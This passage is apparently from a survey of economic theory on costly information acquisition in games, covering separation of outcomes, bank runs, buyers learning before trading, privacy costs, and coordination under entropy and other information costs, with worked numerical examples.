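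With one player and generic payoff functions, the same set of payoffs can arise whether information is free or has to be bought. The player's uninformed value, the most she can get without information, depends only on the fixed prior, so it is the same in every outcome. It is also the least she can get when information is free. With several players, her uninformed value also depends on how the others act. In the investors' game, it is lowest when the other investor's choice always follows the state, and information that lets her match that choice is then valuable. She keeps the whole gain if the information is free, but she may have to spend all of it if she has to buy the information.

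### Auctions and other special games

Economists study many games that aren't generic. In an auction, for instance, a bidder gets the same payoff from every losing bid. Changing those payoffs by small, different amounts would break the ties, but the game would no longer be an auction. Denti and Ravid acknowledge this limitation and add that their notion of genericity is also wrong for a game that unfolds over time but is written as a single table, since many entries in the table describe the same sequence of moves and must be equal.

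Two bidders compete in an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each values the object at 1, and both know this. A private coin toss decides which of them bids 5 and which bids 0, so the seller gets nothing. With given information this is an equilibrium, because to outbid the other, the low bidder would have to pay 5 for an object worth 1.

The ring breaks down if the bidders have to pay even slightly to learn whose turn it is. Bidding 1 is a best response whether the other bids 0 or 5, so each bidder would skip the information and bid 1 every time. Bidding one's value is a best response to any belief in this auction, so separation requires that a bidder learn nothing about her rival. But separation doesn't rule out collusion, since it is still an equilibrium for one bidder to always bid 5 and the other to always bid 0, and this requires no information.

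Denti and Ravid use a concept from Roger Myerson to find out when separation matters. One action *jeopardizes* another if, in every Bayes correlated equilibrium that sometimes recommends the second, the first would be just as good a response to that recommendation. Bidding one's value jeopardizes every other bid in the auction, and both projects jeopardize the market in the investors' original game. Separation rules out a substantial part of the Bayes correlated equilibria if and only if, in some such equilibrium, two recommended actions lead to different beliefs and the same action jeopardizes both.

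The separated outcomes either come arbitrarily close to every Bayes correlated equilibrium or are *nowhere dense*, meaning that every region of the equilibrium set contains a smaller region with no separated outcomes. This is because two recommendations that lead to different beliefs in one Bayes correlated equilibrium do so in almost all of them. If a single action also jeopardizes both recommendations, almost all Bayes correlated equilibria fail separation.

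### A run on a bank

Whether players are given information or acquire it can matter for policy. Denti and Ravid consider a planner who adds up the players' payoffs, doesn't know what they can learn or at what cost, and judges each policy by its worst case. If players are given information, the worst case is the Bayes correlated equilibrium with the lowest total gross value. If they acquire it, the worst case is the Bayes correlated equilibrium with the lowest total uninformed value, because the planner can ignore separation unless certain of the exact payoffs.

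In their example, n investors decide whether to speculate against a troubled bank, which fails if at least θ of them do. The threshold θ is the state, and it measures the bank's strength, or fundamentals. It is always more than 1 and less than n − 1, so no investor can bring down or save the bank against the will of all the others. Each investor's payoff is:

| | Bank fails | Bank survives |
|---|---|---|
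| Speculate | 1 − k | −k |
| Stay out | −x | 0 |

Suppose there are ten investors, with k = 0.5 and x = 1. When they acquire information, in the worst case all ten attack together a quarter of the time and all stay out otherwise, whatever the threshold. An investor who always stayed out would lose 0.25 on average, as would one who always attacked. An investor who knew for free what the others were about to do would gain 0.125 on average. This information is therefore worth 0.375, which is what each investor pays for it in the worst case.

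Let s be the chance that the others bring down the bank without a given player. She gets −xs by staying out and at least s − k by speculating. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at s = k/(1 + x), so her uninformed value cannot fall below −xk/(1 + x). The worst-case total for all n players is therefore −nxk/(1 + x), or −2.5 here. The threshold θ does not appear in this formula.

When information is given, the threshold does matter. Suppose it is either 2 or 8 with equal chance. If it is 2, three investors attack half the time and nobody attacks otherwise. If it is 8, three or six investors attack, with equal chance, and the attack fails. An investor told to speculate thinks the attack will succeed with probability 1/4, the same as before she was told. Her information is worthless, so the total is again −2.5.

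Now suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 5. A successful attack then always involves more investors than a failed one, so an investor who is told to speculate learns that the attack is more likely to succeed. The investors must get some value from that information, and they keep that value if the information is free. In the worst case, three investors attack with probability 21/31, five with probability 9/31 and six with probability 1/31, for a total of about −1.77.

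| Threshold | Worst-case total, information given | Worst-case total, information acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 8, equally likely | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| 5 for certain | −1.77 | −2.50 |

A planner would pay up to 0.73 to replace the uncertain threshold with the certain one if they think investors' information is given, but nothing if they think investors acquire it. For two possible thresholds, Denti and Ravid prove that the two worst cases coincide only if the thresholds differ by at least 3 and neither is too unlikely. For the thresholds 2 and 8 in this example, the probability of 8 must be between 3/8 and 7/8.

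This advice depends on the planner's caution, because she plans for the worst case, in which information costs as much as it is worth. If she knew that it cost much less, she would have a reason to care about the threshold again. She also counts only the investors' payoffs. If they buy their information from a data vendor, part of their loss is the vendor's gain, whereas time and effort spent on research are not transferred to anyone.

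### Later versions of the theory

Denti's web page lists the current version of the paper as *Robust Predictions in Information Acquisition Games*, dated April 2025. The name of its main concept has varied between versions. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* uses *Blackwell correlated equilibrium* for outcomes that can arise from flexible learning with costs that increase in Blackwell's order. By Theorem 1, these are the separated outcomes, and the all-or-nothing result is unchanged.

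The Caltech abstract also states that in Bertrand competition, where firms compete by setting prices, the Bayes correlated equilibrium that is best for consumers may have no separated outcome close to it. To see how such an outcome can fail separation, suppose two firms have the same uncertain cost, learn it, and both charge exactly that. Their profits are zero, but a firm would also earn zero by always charging a price so high that nobody buys from it. That price is a best response whatever the cost turns out to be, so neither firm would pay to learn the cost.

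*Robust Predictions in Information Acquisition Games*, as the paper is now titled, first allows any learning technology, flexible or not. According to Ravid's abstract, obedience is then the only restriction on behaviour, and separation is added only when learning is flexible. The range of possible payoffs is still larger than with given information, and whenever the two ranges differ, the difference matters to some social planner. Ravid's *Working Papers* page describes the restrictions on behaviour as "either highly stringent or virtually negligible" and lists a new application to mechanisms whose participants later trade in an aftermarket.

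### Limiting information or committing to a cost

Another recent approach keeps information free but caps how much the players' actions can jointly reveal about the state. A common measure of this amount is *mutual information*, which the entropy cost is also based on. The cap restricts which outcomes are feasible, but obedience is still the only incentive condition. In some games with linear payoffs, the cap is equivalent to replacing the prior with a less spread-out distribution with the same mean.

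In the investors' game with the lower market return, the worst outcome under given information reveals 0.416 nats about which project is better. A cap at or above that level doesn't affect the worst case. If the cap is zero, the investors' choices can't depend on which project is better, so they earn 1.5 on average whenever they agree. Obedience requires them to agree at least half the time, so the worst case rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

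A cap on information and a cost of information rule out different outcomes. In the original game, where the market pays exactly 0, suppose a coin toss sends both investors either to the market or to the dam. This reveals nothing about the state, so it's feasible under any cap, but it isn't separated. If both investors instead always back the better project, the outcome is separated but infeasible under a cap of zero. Players under a cap also keep the full value of their information, whereas players who buy information may not.

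Applied economists usually want sharper predictions than either approach gives, so they assume a specific formula for the cost of information. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), for example, assumes that each player's cost is proportional to mutual information. Ravid's page summarises work with Elliot Lipnowski on a single decision maker, which finds that knowing both the payoffs and the cost function gives a unique prediction for most payoffs. Knowing only the cost function gives no testable restrictions on behaviour, because an analyst free to choose any payoffs can always find some that explain what the person did.

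## Does nearly free information lead to the same result as free information?

A player who can look at something for free may look and then not use what she sees. If looking costs even a cent, she looks only if it might change what she does. An equilibrium that relies on her having information she doesn't use therefore disappears once the information has a cost. This is why, in the game between the two firms, the follower stopped watching a leader whose move she could predict. In trade, the same logic can make both the buyer and the seller worse off.

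### A buyer who learns before she hears the price

*Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) models a buyer who learns about her value for an object before she sees its price. Suppose that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that the seller has no costs. The buyer can choose any experiment about her value. The seller names a price without seeing the experiment or its signal, and the buyer accepts if her estimate of the value is at least that high.

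If learning is free, the buyer can learn her value exactly. She then buys at price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller charges 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average, while she gets 0.125. This is an equilibrium, but there are others. If she is sure the price will be p, she only needs to know whether her value is above or below p. Any experiment that reveals this is as good for her as full information. Anything else she learns is useless to her, but it matters to the seller because it determines how often he would sell at other prices.

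If the buyer learns only whether her value is above 0.715, her estimate when it is below is 0.3575, so the seller would cut his price to that and sell every time. To keep him at 0.715, she has to know more than she needs to decide whether to buy at that price, so that no other price would earn him more. But she can't know everything, because he would then charge 0.5. One experiment meets both conditions, and with it he would sell only 41% of the time at a price of 0.5, instead of half the time, as he would if she knew her value exactly.

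Ravid and colleagues show that when learning is free, the equilibrium price can be anything from 0.5 to about 0.715. Both players prefer the equilibria with lower prices. At 0.715 the seller earns 0.204 and the buyer gets 0.041, less than a third of what she gets when she learns everything.

### How a cost selects the worst equilibrium

Now let information have a cost, and suppose that a little more of it always costs a little more. The equilibria in which she learns everything disappear:

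1. Suppose the seller charged one price for certain. The buyer would pay only for an experiment with two signals, "buy" and "don't buy", since any further detail would add to the cost and change nothing.
2. The seller would then charge her estimate after one of the two signals. If he charged the lower one, she would always buy, so she needn't have learned anything. If he charged the higher one, she would gain nothing from buying, so learning would again be a waste.
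3. So if she learns at all, the seller must randomise over prices, and he must earn the same profit π from each of them. This means that she buys at price s with probability π/s, for every s in some interval.

As the cost shrinks to zero, the buyer's experiment keeps this last property. The only free-learning equilibrium with this property has a price of 0.715. So every sequence of equilibria with shrinking costs approaches the outcome that is worst for both players.

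In Ravid and colleagues' example, the cost is κ times the variance of the buyer's estimate. The equilibria are:

| Cost of learning | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, and she learns everything | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| κ just above 0 | Nearly always 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 |
| κ = 0.75 | Random, 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| κ = 1 | Random, 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
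| κ = 2 | Random, 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.068 |
| Learning is impossible | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |

When κ is below 1, lowering the cost of information further makes the buyer worse off. Once κ falls below about 0.75, her experiment stops changing, but the seller charges the higher price of 0.715 more and more often as κ falls. The buyer loses more from the higher price than she saves on information.

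If the seller could see her choose the same experiment, he would earn the same from every price between 0.204 and 0.873, so he might as well charge 0.204. She would then always buy, for an average gain of about 0.296. An earlier paper by Roesler and Szentes found that this is the most she can gain from any experiment when the seller sees her choice. This outcome isn't an equilibrium when her choice is covert. If she were sure that the price would be 0.204, she would learn at most whether her value was below that, and the seller would charge more.

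Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than having cheap access to it. A trader known to understand an asset faces a price of 0.5, while a novice who could learn everything about it for a penny faces a price of 0.715.

Production costs can widen the gap. Suppose the object costs the seller 0.5 to make and is worth 0.5 to the buyer on average. If she knew her value, he would charge 0.75 and they would trade a quarter of the time. If learning has any cost, they never trade. For the seller to be willing to randomise, all her possible estimates would have to be above his cost, but they have to average 0.5, which is his cost.

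The result covers a wide class of monotone costs, including the entropy cost, and it still holds if the seller's production cost is random and only he knows it. It is weaker for some other distributions of value, where the limit still gives the seller his lowest profit but may not be the worst outcome for the buyer.

### Prices and products designed for a buyer who learns

The trouble comes partly from the timing. If the seller instead posts his price before the buyer decides whether to learn, then with the same variance cost and κ = 2, he charges 0.375 and she always buys, without learning anything. He earns 0.375 and she gets 0.125, so both do better than in the table.

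He charges less than 0.5, her average value, because at 0.5 she would be indifferent about buying. Any news would then be useful, so she would acquire some and often decide not to buy. At the lower price, learning isn't worth its cost. The discount has to be 1/(4κ), so it grows as the cost of learning falls. At κ = 1.5 he charges one third and she gets 0.167, more than the 0.125 she would get if learning were free and he expected her to learn everything.

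Ichihashi (2018), in *Consumer-Optimal Disclosure with Costly Information Acquisition*, studies this kind of discount when the consumer can pay to see a noisy signal, and finds that some positive cost of information maximises both consumer surplus and total surplus. A cost can also make it credible that a buyer will walk away from an expensive offer without looking into it. Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara (2023), in *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information*, find that buyers benefit from being able to commit to walking away like this.

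A seller can also adjust the quality of what she sells. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Costly Information* (Mensch, Ravid and Thereze, 2026), she offers a menu of qualities and prices, and the buyer sees it before deciding what to learn about how much he values quality. In the standard model, buyers already know how much they value quality. The one who values it most gets the efficient quality, and the others get less than is efficient for them. When learning is costly enough, even the top buyer gets less than the efficient quality. The discount the seller needs to offer to stop a buyer from learning rises with quality, because more is at stake, so she saves money by lowering quality.

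The seller's profit can rise or fall as learning gets cheaper. When learning is very costly, she wants the buyer to learn little, and he can threaten to learn more. Cheaper learning strengthens that threat and lowers her profit. When learning is already cheap, she wants him to be well informed, and he can threaten to learn less. Under some conditions, cheaper learning weakens that threat and raises her profit. Mensch and colleagues also find that when learning is costly enough, the seller needs at most two products, however many possible types of buyer there are.

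In *Playing Favorites with Inattentive Buyers*, Yoon (2025) shows that a seller facing two identical buyers may do best by getting one to learn precisely and leaving the other uninformed.

Pernoud and Yang (2026), in *Bundling against Learning*, limit what a buyer can learn instead of giving information a cost. She can learn one weighted sum of her values for several goods for free, and she chooses which sum at the same time as the seller chooses what to offer and at what prices. Suppose there are two goods, each worth 2 on average, with independent values. If she learned the difference between the two values, her estimates of them would always add up to 4. The seller would then sell only the pair, at a price of 4, and leave her no surplus. Knowing which good she prefers is useless if she can only buy both, so she would rather learn the total. If she learns the total, one best response for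 the seller is to sell only the pair at 3.13, and these two choices form an equilibrium.

In every equilibrium of Pernoud and Yang's model, the buyer learns something that moves her estimates of all the goods' values in the same direction. The seller's best menu is then equivalent to a series of nested bundles, each containing everything in the one below it. Raising the second good's average value to 2.05 produces a menu with that good alone at 1.59 and both goods at 3.16. Pernoud and Yang note that the buyer can do better by learning the difference between the goods' values if she can commit to this before the seller chooses the menu. As in the single-good model, she loses because she can't commit.

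### When the seller already knows the value

In Chatterjee and colleagues' bargaining game, the seller knows what the object is worth to the buyer, so his price may reveal something about its value. Suppose it is worth 100 or 40 with equal chance. The seller names a price, and the buyer can then pay for a test before deciding whether to buy. If she already knew the value, he would charge exactly that and she would gain nothing from the trade.

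Nearly free information can give the buyer far more than free information does. Suppose first that she can use only tests that sometimes confirm a high value and never do so by mistake, and that one that confirms it with probability f costs 2f². If both types of seller ask for the same price p, buying without a test loses her p − 40 whenever the value is low, which is half the time. A conclusive test costs 2 and avoids this loss. So she buys without testing only if p is at most 44. As the cost of testing shrinks to zero, this limit falls to 40, and she gains 30 on average.

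A seller whose object is worth 100 would like to ask for more. But if the buyer paid a higher price without testing, a seller with a low-value object would ask for it too. If the buyer paid it only after a test confirmed that the object was worth 100, a low-value seller would never sell at that price and so would stop asking for it, and the buyer would then have no reason to test. In the equilibria that Chatterjee and colleagues' refinement allows, both types of seller therefore ask for the same low price when information is cheap, and the buyer never uses the test.

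Cheng and Kim let the buyer use any experiment, with a cost of 2 × gap², where the gap is the difference between a high-value object's chance of passing the test and a low-value object's chance. She can now use a test that always passes a high-value object and sometimes passes a low-value one. This allows an equilibrium like the following:

- A high-value seller always asks for 80. A low-value seller asks for 80 one time in 19 and for 40 otherwise.
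- When the price is 80, the buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that the value is low. She runs a test that always passes a high-value object and passes half of the low-value ones, and she buys if the object passes.
- She buys at 40 without a test. If she sees any other price above 40, she assumes that the value is low and refuses.

The low-value seller expects 40 from either price, so he is willing to randomise. The buyer's test costs 0.5 and saves her 1 on average. She doesn't make the test more accurate because, at this gap, a little more accuracy would add as much to the cost as to the savings.

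As the cost of information falls towards zero, the high price can stay at 80. The low-value seller asks this price less and less often, and the buyer still tests. Cheng and Kim prove that equilibria with testing exist whenever the cost scale is below a certain level. The buyer's average gain is about 10, compared with 30 when she can use only confirming tests, so a wider choice of tests can hurt her. Chatterjee and colleagues find that having only confirming tests is best for her.

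Squaring the gap makes a partial test worthwhile because the first small gain in accuracy is almost free and each further gain costs more. If the cost is 4 × gap instead, equal gains cost the same. Under this absolute-linear cost, the buyer, like the doctor earlier, does best with either a conclusive test or none. Without partial tests, the argument about confirming tests applies again, and Cheng and Kim conclude that both types of seller ask for the same price. That price is at most 48 in this example and falls to 40 as the cost approaches zero.

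This conclusion depends on how the buyer breaks ties. Suppose the price is 80 and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the value is low. A conclusive test costs 4 and saves her 4 on average, so every test that always passes a high-value object is equally good for her, including the one that passes half of the low-value ones. If she chooses that test and the low-value seller asks for 80 one time in nine, no one gains by changing, so there is an equilibrium with testing under this cost too. Cheng and Kim's result therefore needs a buyer who either tests conclusively or doesn't test when she is indifferent. With the squared cost, she strictly prefers the partial test.

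### Paying to control what the seller knows

In the models so far, the buyer pays to learn her own value. But a buyer may already know her value and pay to control what the seller learns, for example by using a browser that blocks tracking. Madarász and Pycia (2025), in *Cost over Content*, let the buyer choose from any finite set of experiments about herself. The seller sees her choice and the resulting signal, then sets a price.

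If all the experiments cost the same, then for any one of them there is an equilibrium in which every buyer chooses it. The seller can assume that anyone who chooses differently has the highest possible value and charge her accordingly, so nobody switches. If the costs differ, and the same experiments are cheapest for everyone, buyers choose only from the cheapest ones, whatever those reveal.

The reason is easiest to see with a single round of trade. Suppose some buyers choose a more expensive experiment than the cheapest one. The seller knows that none of them has a lower value than the lowest-value buyer in this group, so he never charges less than her value. She therefore gains nothing from trade, and she would be better off with the cheapest experiment even if she then bought nothing. Once she switches, the same reasoning applies to the buyer with the next-lowest value, and so on until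 nobody chooses the more expensive experiment.

The loss can be large even if the cost of information is tiny. A variant of Madarász and Pycia's example is based on insurance-like markets where the most eager buyers are the most expensive to serve. Buyers' values are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and serving a buyer with value w costs w²/150. If the seller knows nothing about the buyer, he loses money at any price a buyer would accept, so there is no trade.

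Now suppose buyers can prove for free that their value is below $125. The seller charges those who do so $100, serves them for about $85 on average, and both sides gain. But if the proof costs one cent and staying silent costs nothing, nobody provides it, and the market closes again. (Madarász and Pycia put the cutoff at $150, but with that cutoff the seller still can't make a profit at any price.)

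So the set of equilibria shrinks abruptly when the costs stop being equal. Madarász and Pycia use this to explain the *privacy paradox*, the finding that people say they care about privacy but won't take even small steps to protect it. If tracking is the default and avoiding it takes any effort, no buyer avoids it in equilibrium, even if all of them would be better off untracked. This result only requires the seller to see whether a buyer went to extra trouble, not what she did. In this model, a platform that sells buyers' data offers them privacy settings for free and charges the seller, and buyers can end up worse off than if the law banned the trade in data.

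The theorem still holds if the buyer makes the offers, as long as neither side has private information about what the object is worth to the seller. The buyer can then offer the seller exactly that value, whatever he knows about her. The theorem can fail if the informed side makes the offers and also knows something about what the trade is worth to the other side. In Michael Spence's model of education, a student knows better than employers how much her work is worth to them. She pays for schooling to show that she is able, and her wage rises to match what they believe she is worth. Unlike a buyer who faces a monopolist, she keeps the gain from being recognised, so she is willing to pay for it.

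### Which full-information equilibria survive?

These results come from particular games. Denti and Ravid ask the question for games in general. Take any Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the state. Is there a sequence of strictly monotone costs, shrinking to zero, whose equilibria approach it?

Nearly free information can lead to a different result, as the two investors from the last section show. If both know which project is better and the market pays exactly 0, one equilibrium is for both to use the market when the dam is better and to back the bridge when the bridge is better. When the other is in the market, an investor earns 0 whatever she does, so she would earn just as much by always backing the bridge. She can do that without learning which project is better, and she will if learning has any cost. This equilibrium therefore isn't a limit of equilibria as the cost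 goes to 0. The equilibria in which both always back the better project, or both always back the worse one, are limits, because an investor has to know which project is better to match the other's choice.

Denti and Ravid show that, in general, a full-information equilibrium can be reached in this way if and only if there are obedient, separated outcomes arbitrarily close to it. For generic payoffs, such outcomes exist arbitrarily close to every obedient outcome, so every full-information equilibrium is the limit for some sequence of costs. In these games, assuming only that costs are small and strictly monotone therefore rules out none of the full-information equilibria. If only one survives in a model with vanishing costs, that is because of the specific costs the modeller assumed.

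This result doesn't cover the trade model of Ravid and colleagues, because that model's limit isn't a full-information equilibrium. Even when information is nearly free, the buyer ignores much of it. Economists have used vanishing costs to choose among full-information equilibria mainly in coordination games, where several equilibria exist and each player wants to do what the others do.

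## Does costly information make coordination easier or harder?

Two players each decide whether to invest in a joint project of unknown quality θ. Staying out gives a payoff of 0. Investing gives θ if the other player invests too, and θ − 1 if she doesn't. If both players know θ and it is between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria without randomisation, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out. Both players prefer the first, but investing is risky. If θ is 0.2, investing is worthwhile only if the other player invests with probability at least 0.8.

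In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players choose the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose action is a best response to the wider range of beliefs about what the other player will do. Here investing is risk-dominant if θ is above 0.5, and staying out is if θ is below 0.5.

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect this, using models they called *global games*. Suppose each player sees θ with a small private error. A player whose reading is exactly at the cutoff for investing thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be above or below it. She therefore thinks the other will invest with probability 0.5, so her expected payoff from investing is the cutoff minus 0.5. She must be indifferent at the cutoff, so the cutoff is 0.5. As the errors shrink, investing only when the reading is above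 0.5 becomes the only equilibrium, provided that θ is sometimes below 0 and sometimes above 1.

In this theory, players do not control the errors in their readings. If they can pay to make their readings more precise, the cutoff still approaches 0.5 as the cost of precision falls. The result changes when they can choose what kind of information to buy.

### Many equilibria return

Yang (2015), in *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, lets each player choose any experiment about θ at an entropy cost of λ per unit. Let m(θ) be the probability that a player invests in state θ, and p her overall probability of investing. In every equilibrium both players use the same rule, and if they learn anything, it satisfies

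log [m/(1 − m)] = log [p/(1 − p)] + (θ − 1 + m)/λ.

This is the logit rule again, except that the payoff from investing, θ − 1 + m, now includes the other player's probability of investing. Near m = 0.5, raising m by 0.01 raises the left side by 0.04 and the right side by 0.01/λ. If λ is below 1/4, the right side rises faster, and several values of m can solve the equation at the same θ. The rule can then jump from a low value to a high one, and the players have some freedom over where it jumps.

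Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations* (2012), proves that there are infinitely many equilibria whenever λ is below 1/4. It also computes an example in which every θ between −0.6 and 1.6 is equally likely. With λ = 0.3, there is one equilibrium, in which the probability of investing rises smoothly and passes one half at θ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, both players' probabilities of investing can jump at the same cutoff, which can be anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.72. As λ falls to zero, this range widens to all values between 0 and 1.

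Low-cost information can therefore help or hurt players. With λ = 0.1, each player earns about 0.56 before information costs if the cutoff is 0.3, and about 0.47 if it is 0.7. If players instead had accurate but slightly noisy readings, the cutoff would be 0.5 and each would earn about 0.52.

The low cutoffs are possible because players can avoid learning too much. Suppose each player has a very accurate but noisy reading, and one player's is 0.01. She would like to invest if the other does, but she thinks the other's reading may well be negative. If each player learned only whether her own reading was above 0, both could safely invest whenever the answer was yes. Players who can buy any experiment can buy only that answer, and any extra detail would cost more.

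When the players are already fairly sure that θ is between 0 and 1, they may not learn at all. Suppose θ is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and λ is 0.3. If the standard deviation is below about 0.55, there is one equilibrium in which both players always invest and another in which both always stay out, and neither player acquires information in either one.

### The property that decides

Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, show that the number of equilibria depends on whether players' chosen probability of investing jumps or changes continuously with the state.

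Suppose both players' probability of investing rises steadily from 0 to 1 across a narrow band of states centred on 0.3. If one player shifts her whole rule slightly to the right, she invests a little less. The shift changes her action at states spread evenly across the band, where the other player invests half the time on average. Investing at those states is therefore worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so she gains from the shift. Wherever the band is centred, except at 0.5, a player can gain by shifting her rule one way or the other.

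Now suppose that the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.3. If she moves her jump to the right, she stays out in states where the other is sure to invest, and loses 0.3. If she moves it to the left, she invests alone and loses 0.7. She does best to keep her jump at 0.3, and the same is true for a jump at any state between 0 and 1.

A jump requires a player to tell states just below the cutoff from states just above it. Under the entropy cost, as in the task with the dots, this is no harder than telling apart two distant states. Morris and Yang call this *cheap perfect discrimination*. More exactly, turning a rule that is already close to a jump into a jump raises the cost at most in proportion to how much the rule changes. Under this condition, every cutoff between 0 and 1 can be an equilibrium once λ is small.

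*Infeasible perfect discrimination* is the other extreme, where any rule with a jump has an infinite cost. If shifting a rule slightly left or right also changes its cost only slightly, every equilibrium approaches the risk-dominant cutoff as λ shrinks.

Morris and Yang illustrate the range in between with a cost that adds up, over all pairs of states, how differently the player acts in the two states, divided by the distance between the states raised to a power α:

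- With α = 0, distance doesn't matter, and there are many equilibria.
- With α of 2 or more, jumps are infeasible, and the cutoff approaches 0.5.
- With α between 1 and 2, a jump can be affordable and still not worth buying. If the cost uses the absolute difference in the chance of investing, replacing a jump by a slope of width w loses the player a payoff proportional to w and saves her a cost proportional to w<sup>2−α</sup>. For small w the saving is larger, so she never chooses the jump.

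The log-likelihood-ratio cost with weights of 1/(i − j)² corresponds to α = 2. The cost that Hébert and Woodford derived from learning about neighbouring states also rules out jumps. Replacing the entropy cost with either of these therefore leaves one equilibrium instead of many.

Morris and Yang also use a simpler cost, which depends only on the steepest slope of the rule. The table applies both this cost and the entropy cost to Yang's example. (The values of λ are not comparable between the two.)

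| Chance that a player invests | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, λ = 0.3 | 8% | 22% | 78% | 92% |
| Entropy, λ = 0.1, jump at 0.3 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy, λ = 0.1, jump at 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| λ × steepest slope, λ = 0.01 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 100% |
| λ × steepest slope, λ = 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Under the slope cost, the band in which players are unsure narrows from about 0.43 to about 0.05 as λ falls, but stays centred on 0.5.

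### Learning what the other player knows

In Yang's model, players can learn only about θ, so their mistakes are independent. In *Unrestricted information acquisition*, Denti (2023) keeps the entropy cost but also lets each player learn about the other's information, including its errors. The many equilibria then disappear as λ shrinks, and the players coordinate on the risk-dominant action.

The reason is easiest to see at θ = 0.6, with λ = 0.1 and players who each invest half the time overall. By the logit rule, a player's odds of investing depend on what the other does:

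1. If the other invests, investing is worth 0.6, so her odds of investing are e<sup>6</sup>, or 403 to 1.
2. If the other stays out, investing is worth −0.4, so her odds are e<sup>−4</sup>, or 1 to 55.
3. So the outcome in which both invest is 403 times as likely as the one in which only the other does. The outcome in which both stay out is 55 times as likely as the one in which only she invests.
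4. By symmetry, the two outcomes with a single investor are equally likely. Both players investing is therefore 403/55, or about 7.4, times as likely as both staying out.

In general this ratio is e<sup>(2θ−1)/λ</sup>. As λ shrinks toward zero, the ratio grows without limit if θ is above 0.5 and falls to zero if θ is below 0.5. With λ = 0.02 and θ = 0.6, it is about 22,000.

Denti proves a version of this formula for all *potential games*, in which each player's gain from changing her own action equals the change in a single function v(θ, a). Here v is θ if both invest, 1 − θ if neither does, and 0 otherwise. When players can also learn about each other's realised actions, the probability of an action profile a in state θ is proportional to e<sup>v(θ,a)/λ</sup> times the product of the players' overall probabilities of taking those actions. As λ falls to zero, the players coordinate on the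 profile with the highest v, as long as each action in it is the only equilibrium action in some state.

The two-player result weakens if another formula replaces the entropy cost. For a broad family of similar costs, Denti shows that the chance that both players take a given action is at least as high in states where that action is risk-dominant as it is on average. This chance rises as the action becomes less risky, but it need not approach 1. His intuition is that a player can make two mistakes and puts more effort into avoiding the worse one. At θ = 0.6, she loses 0.6 if she stays out while the other invests and 0.4 if she invests alone, so she guards more against staying out.

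Morris and Yang note that this result relies on the entropy cost making the marginal cost of certainty too high. If that marginal cost is low enough, players can coordinate their jumps perfectly and the many equilibria return. They note that the equilibria also return with a continuum of players, because the total number investing then reveals the state even though no single player's action does. Hoshino (2018) finds that a suitably chosen information cost can select any of the complete-information equilibria.

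Letting players learn about each other can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In another of Denti's examples, player 1 wants to match the state and player 2 wants to match player 1. Under the entropy cost, player 1 chooses a signal that is independent of player 2's signal given the state. Player 2 wants to follow player 1's action, including her mistakes, but if his signal tracks those mistakes, the two signals are no longer independent given the state. When information costs are low, no pair of experiments is optimal for both players.

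### Wanting to know the same things

Players who want to act alike often want to learn the same things. Suppose that θ in the investment game is either −0.4 or 1.4, with equal probability, and that a player can learn it for 0.5. If the other player always invests or always stays out, knowing θ is worth only 0.2 to the first. If the other player learns θ and invests only when it is 1.4, knowing it is worth 0.7. So both learn θ in one equilibrium, and neither does in others. The equilibrium with learning isn't always better, since each player nets 0.2 when both learn θ and 0.5 when both invest without learning it.

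Hellwig and Veldkamp show in *Knowing What Others Know* that when many people play a game in which each wants to do what the others do, each also wants to learn what the others learn. This can create several equilibria and makes it hard for people to keep holding different beliefs. If people would rather act differently from others, they also prefer to learn different things.

Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, study how much information players buy when none of them can see how much the others have spent. Their model covers, for example, firms that set prices for competing products without knowing how strong demand is. If each extra dollar improves a player's signal by more than the last, the value of information to her also rises at an increasing rate. She then buys either the best signal or the worst, so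 the choice of information reduces to a game with two options. In some cases, everyone buys the best signal, which could explain why players know as much as standard models assume. Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that their condition on how signals improve with spending is restrictive.

When people learn about the same things, their errors may also move together, and total investment or output can then change for reasons unrelated to anything that affects payoffs. Economists call this *non-fundamental volatility*. Hebert and La'O (2023), in *Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Nonfundamental Volatility*, study it in *beauty contests*, where each person wants her action to be close to both an unknown fact and the average action. In their model, people can learn about both. Hebert and La'O ask which information costs rule out non-fundamental volatility, and which make the outcome efficient,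 meaning that a planner who faced the same costs couldn't improve on it.

The 2020 version shows that the entropy cost guarantees efficient equilibria without non-fundamental volatility. The Fisher information cost, which is the cost of learning about neighbouring states, produces both non-fundamental volatility and inefficiency.

When people's behaviour makes the average action differ sharply between two states, the states can become easier to tell apart if the cost of information depends on how far apart they are, but not under the entropy cost. Each person's action then affects how costly it is for others to learn, and she has no reason to take this into account. Under the entropy cost, irrelevant noise is never worth learning about, because doing so adds to the cost without making the relevant facts easier to learn. When distance matters, a noisy public signal may be easier to read than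 the facts, and people who rely on it will make the same errors.

The property that gives a unique equilibrium in the investment game can thus cause inefficiency in a beauty contest. The efficiency result for the entropy cost doesn't hold in the investment game, where two players can be stuck with a cutoff of 0.7 although both would prefer 0.3.

### Learning from those who went before

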